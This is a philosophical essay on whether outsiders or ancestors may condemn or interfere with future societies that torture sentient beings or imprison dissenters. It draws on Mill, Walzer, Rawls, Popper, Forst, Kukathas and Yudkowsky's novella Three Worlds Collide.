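Manufactured consent is a less clear case. Descendants might design servants who ask to be hurt. Nobody lies to these servants or forces them once they exist, and ordinary people also get many of their desires from an upbringing they did not choose, so an outside origin cannot be enough to make consent worthless. But autonomy includes the capacity to revise one's view of how to live. If the servants could never come to want anything else, their makers decided the answer in advance, and asking their permission is only a formality. If they can think it over and some of them refuse, the agreement of the others is more credible.

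### Cultural exemptions when animals bear the cost

Governments already face a small version of this conflict when a community asks to be exempt from a law against cruelty. British law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, with an exception for halal and kosher meat. The philosopher Jonathan Birch finds the exception understandable, but in *The ethical quandary of non-stun animal slaughter* (2026) he argues that religious freedom does not justify the high level of non-stun slaughter in the United Kingdom.

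*Multiculturalism and animal cruelty* (2004), by the political philosopher Chris Bertram, was prompted by Paula Casal's 2003 article *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Animals?* Bertram imagines a religion that requires an unusually cruel method of slaughter for any meat its followers eat, but allows them to be vegetarians. A follower can obey both the religion and the ordinary cruelty law by giving up meat. Bertram concludes that the law makes the religion more demanding but does not violate religious freedom. That leaves the animal's interest in not suffering to be weighed against the believer's interest in having more choices. Some readers doubted that halal and kosher methods are crueller than ordinary ones, and Bertram asked them to assume it for the sake of the argument.

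The economist John Quiggin objected that the same reasoning would let a government hold elections on a minority's holy day, since voting is often voluntary too. He is right that calling a practice voluntary is a poor answer to a complaint of discrimination. But a government can offer early voting with little burden on anyone, whereas an exemption from a cruelty law leaves the animal to suffer whatever pain the law would have prevented.

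Exemptions are harder to justify when the harm falls on animals rather than on the people exempted. If the law excuses a Sikh motorcyclist from wearing a helmet, most of the extra risk falls on him. An animal does not share the faith of the people who kill it and gains nothing from their exemption.

Casal has also written about customs such as bullfighting and whaling. According to a summary in Faunalytics' *Cruel Customs And The Conditional Value Of Tradition*, she argues that nobody has a duty to preserve traditions that violate individuals' basic interests. She disagrees with defenders who say a culture would die without its cruel custom. She argues that cultures are temporary collections of largely independent traits, many of them developed elsewhere, and gives examples of cultures that lost a tradition and remained robust.

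Galgut (2019) argues in *A Critique of the Cultural Defense of Animal Cruelty* that a ritual's importance to its followers does not justify harming animals. She also thinks outsiders are entitled to judge another culture's practices.

If Casal is right about culture, the citizens in the cruelty case could free their victims and keep their poetry, festivals and elections. Her claim is most convincing for bullfights, and less convincing for a society whose whole economy depended on a cruel practice, as some economies have depended on slavery. Ending the practice might transform that society, and its citizens could truthfully say they were losing their way of life, although that way of life had depended on harming others.

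### The same charge against people today

In *Afterword*, a chapter on multiculturalism and animal rights, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka agrees that no group, including the majority, can use tradition to avoid justifying how it treats animals. Mainstream practices in Western societies involve billions of animals every year, and he thinks their treatment is almost certainly unethical because it sacrifices the animals' most basic interests to trivial human ones. Yet people are scandalized when an immigrant eats a dog and ignore millions of factory-farmed pigs.

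Kymlicka traces this double standard partly to colonialism. European colonizers, who hunted foxes themselves, treated kindness to animals as a test of civilization. Because they assumed that other peoples were uncivilized, they concluded that those peoples must mistreat animals. People who imagine the cruelties of the distant future can easily make a similar mistake by recoiling from the unfamiliar and overlooking the suffering they already pay for.

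An outside civilization could describe the present in much the same terms as the cruelty case. Many people live well, elect their governments and keep enormous numbers of sentient animals that had no say in it. Carlsmith recounts a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by slow-moving aliens who practise something like factory farming. A visitor to Earth would be in Fridman's position, with humans in place of the aliens.

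The comparison is inexact because "severe pain" does not describe every farm animal's life. Some live fairly well and die quickly, and most Western laws try to limit suffering at slaughter. Farmers also want meat and do not want to cause pain for its own sake. But the citizens in the cruelty case may not want that either, and a hen with a broken leg is no better off because nobody intended the injury. As with the breeder's dog, the fact that most farm animals would not exist without farming does not excuse how people treat them once they are alive.

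People today argue openly about farming and can change the law. An outsider might see that as a reason to give them time, but the treatment of pigs would still not be a matter for humans alone.

In this comparison, the argument implies only that "it's our own business" is a bad answer to the outsider's complaint, not that the outsider may invade. Some readers may overlook this limit and think the comparison refutes the argument, because it seems absurd that human self-government could fail to protect a chicken farm from outside judgment.

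Our own conduct doesn't make our criticism of descendants mistaken either, since a thief can be right that burglary is wrong. Casal makes a related point that if legislators could ban a cruel practice only when every comparable practice was also illegal, they would have to repeal existing bans. Kymlicka accepts that reformers cannot tackle everything at once, but his argument supports concentrating on the majority's own institutions. That seems like good advice for ancestors too, because descendants may inherit cruel practices from them.

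### What a defender and a critic conclude

A defender of the argument concludes that the citizens' choice, however free and informed, gives them no authority over the beings they hurt. If outsiders should leave the civilization alone, there must be some other reason, such as the danger that intervening would make things worse. The defender can still tolerate the paperclip makers and the adults who choose pain for themselves.

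A critic concludes that the argument depends on a prior decision about who counts as a victim. That is a moral judgment, and the descendants may have judged differently. A liberal who promised to let them choose their own values is then overruling them on one of the most important moral questions. The critic can add that people who burned heretics also believed they were preventing harm to others, because they thought heresy endangered their neighbours' souls.

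The critic is right that the argument isn't neutral, but neither is letting the powerful decide who counts. That rule would have protected any slaveholder who sincerely believed that slaves did not matter. The comparison with heresy is also weaker than it looks, because people of any religion can see an injured animal cry out and try to escape, while nobody could examine a soul for damage.

The critic's objection is therefore weak in the cruelty case and stronger where there is little evidence of suffering. Ancestors and descendants might agree on every fact about how a strange machine works and still disagree about whether it can feel. The ancestors could then urge caution, but they could not point to a victim whom both sides have reason to recognise.

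## How severe the harm must be to justify interference

Someone who hears a neighbour slap a child may think the slap was wrong and still have no right to break down the door, though almost anyone may break it down if the neighbour is drowning the child. The citizens in the cruelty case cannot defend their practice as their own affair, but that leaves open how severe the harm must be before outsiders may use force. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to states. Their answers are a reasonable place to start, since Jefferson thought successive generations relate to each other like independent nations.

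### Mill's rule against fighting for other people's freedom

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill wrote that an aggressive war "for an idea" is as criminal as one for territory or revenue. But he thought a country was sometimes justified in fighting when nobody had attacked it, and he wanted philosophers to work out when.

Mill's answer depended on who was fighting whom. He thought no country should help a government keep down its own people. When a people rebels against native rulers, foreigners may support them with words but should seldom send troops. When the rulers are foreign, or survive only because a foreign army props them up, outsiders may step in to restore the balance. His example was Hungary, which seemed likely to win its freedom from Austria until Russia sent an army to help the Austrians. He also accepted that neighbours may demand a compromise in a civil war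 if neither side can win soon, or if the winner could keep the loser down only with great cruelty.

The rule against helping rebels rests on Mill's view that people learn to value free institutions by struggling for them, so those who cannot defeat their own rulers will soon lose any liberty that foreigners give them. Even if this is true of constitutions, it has little to do with rescue. A prisoner rescued from a torture chamber is out of pain whether or not she helped free herself. Some of the victims in the cruelty case might be as helpless as infants, and it would be absurd to ask them to prove that they want freedom.

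Part of Mill's worry still applies, because if outsiders free the beings and go home, citizens who still want the practice will probably start it again.

Mill's discussion of the Mormons in *On Liberty* comes closer to the cruelty case. He strongly disapproved of polygamy but denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilized, as long as the sufferers do not ask outsiders for help and those who dislike the arrangement may leave. The beings in the cruelty case cannot leave, and some of them may be able to ask for help only by screaming.

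Mill meant his rules on intervention only for nations he considered civilized, such as those of Christian Europe. He wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one as soon as possible, though they could still be wronged as individuals. *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire* (Beaumont and Li, 2022) argues that Mill accepted paternal rule over an existing empire, to prepare its people for self-government, but opposed aggression to create one. Even on this reading, the exclusion is a bad model for dealing with descendants. Nearly everyone who wants to intervene thinks the other side is morally backward, so a rule that protects only civilized peoples would not protect descendants when they most need it.

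### Acts that shock the conscience

The political theorist Michael Walzer kept much of Mill's respect for self-determination but dropped Mill's exception for barbarians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed armed intervention against acts "that shock the moral conscience of mankind" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*). He also required the intervening state to have a reasonable expectation of success.

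In *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2004) argued that only massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement "in progress" could justify invading another country. He concluded that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not a humanitarian intervention. Saddam Hussein's government had killed enormous numbers of Kurds and Shia, but it had done so years earlier, and an army that arrived in 2003 was too late to rescue them.

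The cruelty case seems to meet this standard, because the beings are in severe pain now and somebody could still help them. It also involves a kind of mass enslavement, which is on Walzer's list. But Walzer had human victims in mind, so anyone who extends his list to other sentient beings has to defend doing so.

The older phrase about conscience is a less reliable guide, since for centuries most Europeans were deeply shocked by heresy but not by the Atlantic slave trade. Walzer's later list is more reliable because an observer can find out whether a massacre is happening without asking whether it shocks people.

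States can also do wrong by staying out. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, describes how Walzer's discussion followed a wider debate that moved from the right to intervene towards cases like Rwanda, where it might be wrong not to. If states have a duty to intervene, someone has to decide which state bears it and whether it ends with the rescue or includes repairing the damage. Michael Doyle, in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, thinks people today try to follow three principles that contradict each other: helping victims regardless of borders, respecting national self-determination, and accepting that no government stands above the states.

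### Decent peoples and outlaw states

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal countries should accept some non-liberal societies as equals and impose no military, economic or diplomatic sanctions on them. He called these societies "decent hierarchical peoples". They are peaceful, consult the groups that make up their population, and respect a short list of human rights, including freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Rawls imagined one called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but the government takes dissent seriously.

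Outlaw states, by contrast, wage aggressive wars or violate basic human rights. In a footnote, Rawls imagined an outlaw state that resembles the cruelty case. Like the society of the Aztecs, it threatens no law-abiding neighbour but enslaves its lower class and keeps the younger members for human sacrifice. He would first try to convince its rulers that cooperation would benefit them, and that nobody can cooperate with them while this continues. If the violations were egregious and sanctions did not work, he would accept force.

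Mulligan (2015), in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance*, objects to Rawls's category of illiberal states that liberals must tolerate. He argues that people can have three grounds for tolerating something bad:

- The means of stopping it may be worse than the thing itself. A homeowner may put up with noisy squirrels in the attic if the only remedy is a lethal trap.
- Stopping it may have worse side effects. A family may invite a racist relative to Christmas dinner because he is depressed and would get worse if they left him out.
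- Stopping it may be wrong in itself, as when a government silences hateful speech that people have a right to utter.

Mulligan thinks none of these grounds normally protects an illiberal state, because outsiders can choose a response that fits the offence. He argues that North Korea deserves economic sanctions and Kazanistan peaceful pressure. For Turkey as it was when he wrote, he suggests private messages of disapproval, the promise of aid and the prospect of joining the European Union. He reserves military force for the most egregious violations.

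He also gives an example of a mild response to a severe harm. The Kenyan organisation Maendeleo Ya Wanawake helped develop an alternative rite of passage so that communities could give up female genital mutilation but keep a ceremony.

Mulligan's disagreement with Rawls is partly about what "intolerance" means. Mulligan counts some criticism as intolerance, but if criticism is not interference, someone can send Kazanistan's leaders a critical letter and still tolerate them. The two disagree in substance about incentives, since Rawls opposed subsidies that reward other peoples for becoming more liberal.

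Mulligan claims that it would be unjust to invade Turkey even if the government surrendered at once, nobody died and the country became fully liberal. Since this invasion has no bad consequences, it must be wrong for another reason, which Mulligan says is that states that have made honest efforts to liberalise are owed respect. This fits badly with his quick dismissal of the third ground for tolerance, that intervention is intrinsically wrong. He rejects that ground because some interventions against illiberal states are just. It seems more plausible that a society's claim to run its own affairs always counts against invading it, but that a severe enough harm can outweigh this claim.

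That claim still has some weight in the cruelty case. The citizens have no right to keep the beings in pain, but they do have a right to run their schools, courts and elections. An occupying army would take over all of these as well as the places where the beings suffer, so a raid that only freed the beings would be much easier to justify.

### Three Worlds Collide

Yudkowsky wrote the 2009 science fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human spaceship meet an alien ship, translate its archives and learn that the aliens eat their own children. A parent may have a hundred young, of which only about one survives. The young can talk, and they protest as the adults swallow them. The human ship's engineer later works out that the young probably stay in pain for about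 a month while they are digested.

The aliens, whom the crew call Babyeaters, love their children and regard the killing as a noble sacrifice. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They have the technology to limit themselves to one birth each but have chosen not to use it.

The ship's pilot wants to destroy the alien vessel and raise an army to save the children. Another officer asks what will happen when the rescued children grow up and want to eat their own children. The crew don't want to exterminate the species or imprison it forever. One crew member suggests altering the aliens so that they bear a single child, but the crew's expert on alien minds thinks the altered aliens would grow up loathing themselves. Akon, the ship's commander, refuses to fire on aliens who have not fired first.

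Then a ship arrives from a third and much more powerful species, the Superhappies. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic unhappiness among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. Both the Babyeaters and humans horrify them. Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain in their lives. The Superhappies' envoy replies that human children made no such choice, and that when children are hurt they only want the pain to stop.

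The Superhappies propose a compromise. The Babyeaters will eat their young only before the young become conscious, and the Superhappies expect to have to force the Babyeaters to accept this. Humans must give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies will develop a sense of humour and make art that humans enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will have extra infants and eat them before they become conscious. Akon admits that this is a better offer than the humans had planned to make to the Babyeaters.

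In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, Akon accepts the offer, and the Superhappies deal with the Babyeaters and then come to Earth. By then many people have killed themselves, and some parents have killed their children, rather than let the aliens change them. Akon is afraid but goes aboard, and lives happily ever after.

In the other ending, an officer called the Confessor, who guards the crew's sanity, stuns Akon and takes command. The crew return to a human colony and make its star explode, which cuts the aliens' route to Earth and kills fifteen billion people. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and save their children. In the comments on the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, Yudkowsky told readers that this ending would become the true one only if one of them suggested it before he posted the first.

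The Superhappies' case against humanity closely resembles the humans' case against the Babyeaters. In both, children suffer without consenting, and the adults sincerely believe the suffering belongs in a good life. Anyone who would invade the Babyeaters but wants the Superhappies to leave humans alone has to explain the difference.

The most obvious difference is severity, since being digested for a month is far worse than breaking a finger. This defence works only if severity is measured by how bad the harm is for the child. If it were measured by how much the harm shocks outsiders, the Superhappies would be justified in intervening against almost anything, because they find all suffering unbearable.

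Another difference is that most human children grow up and can decide for themselves whether they are glad they can feel sorrow, while a child who has been eaten never can. The Superhappies could also help human children without changing everyone. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested switching off the capacity for pain by default and letting people turn it on if they wished. That would address the complaint about children's suffering and leave adults free to live as they do now.

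These differences justify much stronger action against the Babyeaters than against humanity, but the Superhappies may still be right about some things. Akon begins to wonder why humans only partly numb the broken finger of a screaming ten-year-old, and it is hard to think of a good answer.

In the story, the Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old, tells Akon that the survivors of his era nearly attempted a coup when their descendants legalised rape. Akon has grown up with that law and assumes they were prudes. Most readers will agree with the survivors that the law was terrible, but they may not agree that it justified a coup.

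### A hundred billion citizens and one billion beings in pain

Suppose the civilization in the cruelty case has 100 billion flourishing citizens and keeps one billion beings in severe pain. Let a year of flourishing count as +10, a year of severe pain as −100, and a year that is neither good nor bad as 0. These scores are invented, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can measure welfare this way, but they help show where moral views differ.

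A classical utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare. The citizens contribute 1,000 billion units a year and the beings' pain subtracts 100 billion, which leaves 900 billion. On this view the future is much better than an empty one. If the pain were ten times worse, at −1,000 a year for each being, the total would be zero.

The utilitarian can still want the practice to end. Suppose abolishing it would cost each citizen half a unit a year and raise the beings' welfare to zero. The total would then be 950 billion, up from 900 billion. Abolition raises the total as long as it costs each citizen less than one unit, or a tenth of their welfare.

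People with a suffering-focused view think reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness. The strictest of them count only suffering, so they score this future at −100 billion however many happy citizens there are, and prefer an empty universe. A more moderate version gives suffering extra weight. If each unit of suffering counts ten times, the total is zero, and any higher weight makes it negative. The strict version strangely implies that a galaxy full of happy people is worse than no galaxy if one of them has a toothache. Some people avoid this by saying that only extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, but they must then say where extreme suffering begins.

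On a rights view, each being has a claim against torture that benefits to other people cannot cancel, no matter how many people benefit. The citizens therefore wrong all one billion of their victims, and would still be wronging someone if they kept only one. Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child. The rights view alone does not settle whether a future containing such torture is better than an empty one.

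The table shows what happens when the numbers change. It leaves out the citizens' own minor pains.

| Citizens | Beings in pain | Classical sum per year | Suffering only | Rights view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 billion | +900 billion | −100 billion | 1 billion wronged |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 0 | −1,000 billion | 10 billion wronged |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | −1,000 billion | −2,000 billion | 20 billion wronged |
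| 1,000 billion | 1 billion | +9,900 billion | −100 billion | 1 billion wronged |
| 100 billion | 1 | almost +1,000 billion | −100 | 1 wronged |

Multiplying the citizens by ten makes the future look far better to a classical utilitarian and makes no difference to the others.

### Adding the costs of force

These totals don't include the harm a war would do. Suppose a neighbouring power could try to end the practice by force, and the fighting would kill one billion citizens who each had forty good years left, destroying 400 billion units of welfare. If the war succeeded, it would spare the beings forty years of pain, worth 4,000 billion units. Leaving aside the wounded and the bereaved, a classical utilitarian would favour the war if it had more than a one in ten chance of success, even though they think the civilization is very good overall.

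The result changes if reformers inside the country would end the practice in two years anyway. The war would then prevent only 200 billion units of suffering, and a utilitarian should oppose it even if it were certain to succeed.

Someone with a suffering-focused view might condemn the civilization and still oppose the war, because a long conflict could cause more agony than it ended. But the strictest version of that view seems to favour killing everyone painlessly, if that were possible. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarians have a similar problem. With enough power, they could in theory produce more pleasure by using the atoms in people's bodies for something that feels pleasure more efficiently. He observes that theories that rank whole worlds by their goodness tend to ignore boundaries between people. This is a good reason not to attack a civilization just because such a theory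 ranks its future low.

A rights theorist can say that outsiders may use force to defend the beings against the people who hurt them. But the billion dead would include children and citizens who had campaigned against the practice, and they have rights too. Some rights theorists accept unintended deaths if they are few enough relative to the number of people rescued. Others would allow only a narrower operation. All of them would reject a war that killed a billion people to rescue a single victim, although that victim suffers as great a wrong as any of the billion in the original case.

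### Rescue as a pretext for conquest

In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that Spain could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas, partly to save the innocent people they sacrificed. His opponent, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, replied that the war would kill far more innocent people than the sacrifices did. Spain had already taken much of the continent by then. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Mussolini's government likewise claimed to be ending slavery there. Both invaders wanted territory, although the victims of sacrifice and slavery were real.

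A critic of intervention can conclude that any rule permitting wars of rescue will mostly help conquerors, because powerful states decide for themselves when a foreign practice is cruel enough to justify war. They tend to notice cruelty in countries they already want to control and, as Kymlicka's account of colonial attitudes to animals suggests, are likely to overlook similar cruelty at home.

Mulligan considers a version of this objection, which holds that states always act in their own interests and talk about human rights to look respectable. He agrees that this is partly true, but says that in his experience of the American national security community, officials genuinely struggle to balance national interests with moral obligations. This is weak evidence, since officials can be sincere and still persuade themselves that their country's interests are everyone's interests.

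A more convincing view is that false claims of rescue do not make real rescues wrong. Criminals sometimes pose as police officers, and people respond by asking for identification. Strict conditions that outsiders can check serve the same purpose for wars of rescue.

One condition is necessity, which means that no less forceful measure would work. Governments must first try persuasion, sanctions and offers of help, unless the victims would die in the meantime. Another condition is proportion, which means that the harm the intervention does, including harm to the victims, must not be excessive compared with the harm it prevents. Las Casas in effect applied this test to Sepúlveda's argument. There must also be a reasonable prospect of success, so a hopeless war is wrong even in an excellent cause.

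Some conquerors will falsely claim to meet the conditions, as the critic may object, but the conditions give other people something definite to challenge. Anyone can ask whether the killing was still going on, whether the invader had tried anything else, and whether it left once the victims were safe. If it kept the silver mines, that suggests it had a motive other than rescue.

In the cruelty case, the harm is severe enough to justify some force. But the conditions would rule out the billion-death war if sanctions or a limited raid could free the beings, or if the citizens were close to abolishing the practice themselves. They would also rule out a war that would probably end with the citizens winning and treating the beings worse. Even if a war met the conditions, freeing the beings would not entitle the victors to choose the citizens' religion or write their laws on other subjects.

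## Descendants who persecute dissenters

The society in the closure case begins by outlawing dissent. Suppose that after a free debate, a large majority votes to make criticising the official philosophy a crime, and the courts begin imprisoning critics. The prisons are clean, and most citizens are content. Unlike the victims in the cruelty case, many of the prisoners took part in the debate and lost the vote. A liberal who wants to leave descendants alone has to decide whether to do so even when they persecute each other.

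### Popper's paradox

In an endnote to the seventh chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper described a "paradox of tolerance", in which a society that tolerates even people who are out to destroy tolerance will let them destroy it. Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as people can answer them with argument and public opinion keeps them in check. But he claimed a right to use force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols".

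Popper is less cautious at the end of the note, where he wrote that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder. According to Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, which draws on his letters and later essays, he nevertheless placed the limit at violence, direct incitement to it, or a serious threat of it. He said in a 1978 letter that he had proposed the paradox only incidentally, not as his main statement about tolerance.

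In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk says he thinks a free society must stop people who attack others or try to overthrow the social order by force, but may not jail people merely for holding and expressing ugly views. He points out that attitudes to minorities have improved over recent decades in many democracies that let bigots speak. This is good evidence that tolerance can survive intolerant talk, although in most of those countries the bigots were not close to taking power.

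Descendants who imprison their critics have gone past Popper's limit on any of these readings. They might still quote him in their defence, saying that the critics are intolerant and endanger everyone's peace. As Mounk observes, people with opposite politics already use the paradox against each other. But Popper's condition about argument means that his note does not justify arresting critics who were only publishing pamphlets, if the government could have published replies.

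### Rawls on the intolerant sect

In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) discusses a religious sect that would suppress other faiths if it could. He first argues that the sect would have no grounds to complain if others refused to tolerate it, because a complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept. Someone who would jail heretics, for example, could not object on principle if others jailed him for heresy.

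The sect might reply that it makes no exception for itself, since it believes that everyone, including its own members, must obey God and accept the truth. Rawls answers with the original position, his thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own religion or place in society. They would not let any single authority settle religious questions for everybody, and each would insist on an equal right to decide their own religious duties.

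The sect's lack of standing to complain doesn't entitle the tolerant to suppress it, because other people can still object to the injustice. Rawls lets the tolerant restrict the sect's freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. When the constitution is secure, they should leave the sect free, partly because people who benefit from just institutions tend to become loyal to them. If the sect is too strong or growing too fast to be won over in this way, Rawls says philosophy alone cannot settle what to do. McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, argues that a Rawlsian state should tolerate certain kinds of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

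Rawls also wants the danger to be established by experience. Rousseau believed that people could never live in peace with neighbours they thought were damned, so he would not tolerate religions that taught there was no salvation outside the church. Rawls replies that experience has not confirmed this belief.

Rawls says that the tolerant may force the intolerant to respect other people's liberty, and he does not require a threat to the constitution before they stop actual persecution. The sect may preach that heretics belong in prison, but if its members lock one in a cellar, the police may free him. This distinction matters for the closure case because the majority there has gone beyond preaching.

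### Whether stopping persecutors is intolerant

The persecutors could say that anyone who stops them is also intolerant. Forst, in *Toleration in Conflict*, replies that this confuses rejecting toleration as a norm with refusing to tolerate that rejection. He thinks the two look equivalent only to someone who believes that every limit to toleration is arbitrary. The literary theorist Stanley Fish has pressed roughly that view against liberals.

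Forst therefore has to show how to draw a limit that isn't arbitrary. In an essay for a collection that McKinnon co-edited, he proposes two tests. Reciprocity forbids people to claim rights they deny to others, or to put their own reasons beyond question. A sect fails this test even if its members sincerely say they would want to be forced towards the truth if they were wrong, because they alone have decided what the truth is. Generality requires reasons that everyone affected could accept, so Catholics and Protestants could not justify persecuting atheists just by agreeing to it between themselves.

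In the closure case, the ban on criticising the official philosophy burdens only people who disagree with it, and the philosophy's supporters remain free to attack every other one. The dissenters could reasonably reject such a rule, even though the majority may point out that it applies to everyone equally.

Rossi (2012), in *Can Tolerance Be Grounded in Equal Respect?*, objects that accounts like Forst's are self-defeating because they require equal treatment of all conceptions of the good, but cannot set a limit to tolerance without violating that requirement. Forst can reply that he owes equal respect to people, so a doctrine that requires its followers to silence others may be treated less favourably than one that does not. This seems right, although Forst must then admit that the limit favours some ways of life over others. He also warns that people have often used the slogan "No toleration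 towards the intolerant!" to excuse distrust of whole groups, such as Jews and atheists.

Godfrey-Smith, in work he began with Ben Kerr, addresses the charge of inconsistency by separating levels of decision. The base level consists of choices that do not interfere with anyone, whichever option a person picks. First-order decisions are about whether to interfere with those choices, and second-order decisions are about whether to interfere with that interference.

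Suppose two men live together as a couple, and a neighbour threatens them to make them stop. The couple's choice is at the base level, and the neighbour's threat is first-order intolerance. The police who arrest him show second-order intolerance, but they still tolerate the couple's choice of partner and everyone else's. A police chief who disciplines an officer for ignoring the threat makes a third-order decision. Protecting the couple is consistent with arresting the neighbour. A contradiction arises when someone interferes with a policy they follow themselves, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of a homophobe who will not tolerate homophobes. Ancestors who jailed their own critics while trying to prevent censorship in the year 3000 would contradict themselves in the same way.

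A consistent combination of policies may still be unjustified. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr raised the objection that if we tolerate the couple out of respect for free choices, then arresting the neighbour compromises our ideals, because he freely chose to threaten them. In the case of speech, Godfrey-Smith answers that the freedom worth protecting is the freedom to make up one's own mind, which is narrower than free choice in general. He takes this idea from a 1972 paper by Scanlon. A censor goes beyond this freedom by stopping other people from hearing what they might need to make up their own minds.

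But protecting free speech can become a reason to control almost everything. Godfrey-Smith notes that higher-order decisions quickly become very intolerant if their only purpose is to secure freedom at the base. An ancestor who reasoned this way would want to stop future censors, then anyone who might tolerate the censors, then anyone who might let those people into office.

### When the persecutors live centuries away

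In a 1963 lecture Popper told a story about a community in the Indian jungle that believed all life was holy, including the lives of tigers. The community disappeared, because "the tigers did not reciprocate". The tigers could harm the community, but a government in the year 3000 cannot imprison anybody alive today, so self-defence gives people now no reason to act against it. Reciprocity gives them little reason either, because descendants who silence each other are not denying tolerance to their ancestors.

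Rawls allows the tolerant to restrict the intolerant only when both their own security and their institutions are at stake. Someone could argue that free institutions belong to all the generations that build them, so an attack on them in the year 3000 is an attack on something of ours. Even so, that attack would not threaten our own security, however much we care about the institutions.

Ancestors would also struggle to meet Popper's and Rawls's conditions for using force. If they acted in advance, they would do so before the persecutors had refused to listen to argument, and probably before the persecutors existed. They would also be relying on predictions, which can be badly wrong, as Rousseau's mistake shows.

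The best remaining reason to object is the dissenters' own claim. A passer-by may stop a mugging even if the mugger is no threat to her, because the victim has a right not to be robbed. Similarly, people who will never live under a persecuting government can object on behalf of those who will. Rawls's remark about forcing the intolerant to respect others' liberty supports this, since it depends on the rights of the persecuted rather than on danger to the rescuer.

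The majority cannot defend the ban by saying that the dissenters lost a fair vote in ordinary politics, because the ban stops them from campaigning to win the next one, as the pacifist still can.

If everyone instead voted for the ban, it would at first silence nobody who wanted to speak. But Rawls holds that people who accept a religious authority always remain free to change their minds, and the same seems true of people who accept a political philosophy. A woman who votes for the ban at thirty and begins to doubt at fifty still has a complaint if the police arrest her, and her children never voted for it.

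Some dissenters may not want protection. When protesters tried to stop Germaine Greer from lecturing at Cardiff University in 2015, she said she did not think anyone had a "God-given right to speak". She could waive only her own claim to be heard, not other people's.

The claim also depends on the penalty, and is much weaker for a critic who faces a small fine than for one who faces execution. Even a strong claim does not show that outsiders may invade, and Walzer does not list censorship among the reasons for invading. Unlike many victims in the cruelty case, dissenters can say what help they want, and they may prefer smuggled books to a foreign army.

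### Minorities within minorities

Mill would have left the Mormons alone partly because unhappy members could leave. Philosophers have long argued about whether the freedom to leave is enough when a religious or cultural minority mistreats some of its own members, such as women or heretics. They call these members internal minorities, or minorities within minorities. As Heyd reports, Kymlicka warns that tolerating a group can mean sacrificing the rights of individuals inside it.

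The political theorist Chandran Kukathas grounds toleration in freedom of conscience and relies heavily on the freedom to leave. According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), a review of his book *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas holds that minority groups should get no special rights but may run themselves illiberally, and that members who don't like it can leave.

Kukathas's wariness of power adds to the appeal of this position. A state with the power to make every group liberal could also impose its own mistakes on all of them. In *Under Liberalism, a "Civil" War Avoids a Nasty, Actual One*, an interview with Aaron Ross Powell, Kukathas said that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about questions such as euthanasia and abortion. They can move apart, fight until the stronger side wins, or compromise, often without settling the question. Moving apart is clearly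 better than fighting when there is room for it.

In an influential 1990s essay on internal minorities, Leslie Green argued that the freedom to leave is not enough. Most people do not choose their religion or culture, and leaving may mean losing their family, friends and much of their sense of who they are. A member who stays because leaving would be so painful does not necessarily accept how the group treats her. Green thought internal minorities have rights against their own group as well as against the state.

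Susan Moller Okin added that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. In some groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and depend on their husbands for money. They may also have learned from childhood that a good woman would never think of leaving. A rule that relies on members being able to leave therefore protects educated men most, although they probably have the least reason to go.

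Leaving is also the wrong remedy for some complaints. Halley's *Culture Constrains* discusses the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member who had married outside the tribe, challenged the rule, and in 1978 the United States Supreme Court held that federal law did not let her sue the tribe over it. It would have been strange to tell Martinez that she was free to leave, because she wanted her children to belong. Political dissenters are often in a similar position, since they want to stay in their country and change it.

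Kukathas can reply that other members have a say in what their group is like, and that nobody can demand membership on her own terms. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants her church to rewrite its creed, but a poor one to someone whose church beats her. Green and Okin seem right that the freedom to leave does not excuse everything a group does to those who stay, but Kukathas is right that it is among the most important protections they can have. Imprisoning critics fails even his test, because prisoners can't leave. A society that let its critics go abroad with their savings would be much easier to tolerate than one that imprisoned them.

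### What it takes to leave

In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) considers how the right to leave depends on the group, the society that the leaver hopes to enter, and the leaver's standing. Michał Dudek asks what makes leaving a real option and what people give up by leaving. At a minimum, people need to know that other ways of life exist and that they are allowed to leave. They also need the means to travel and support themselves, and a place that will take them.

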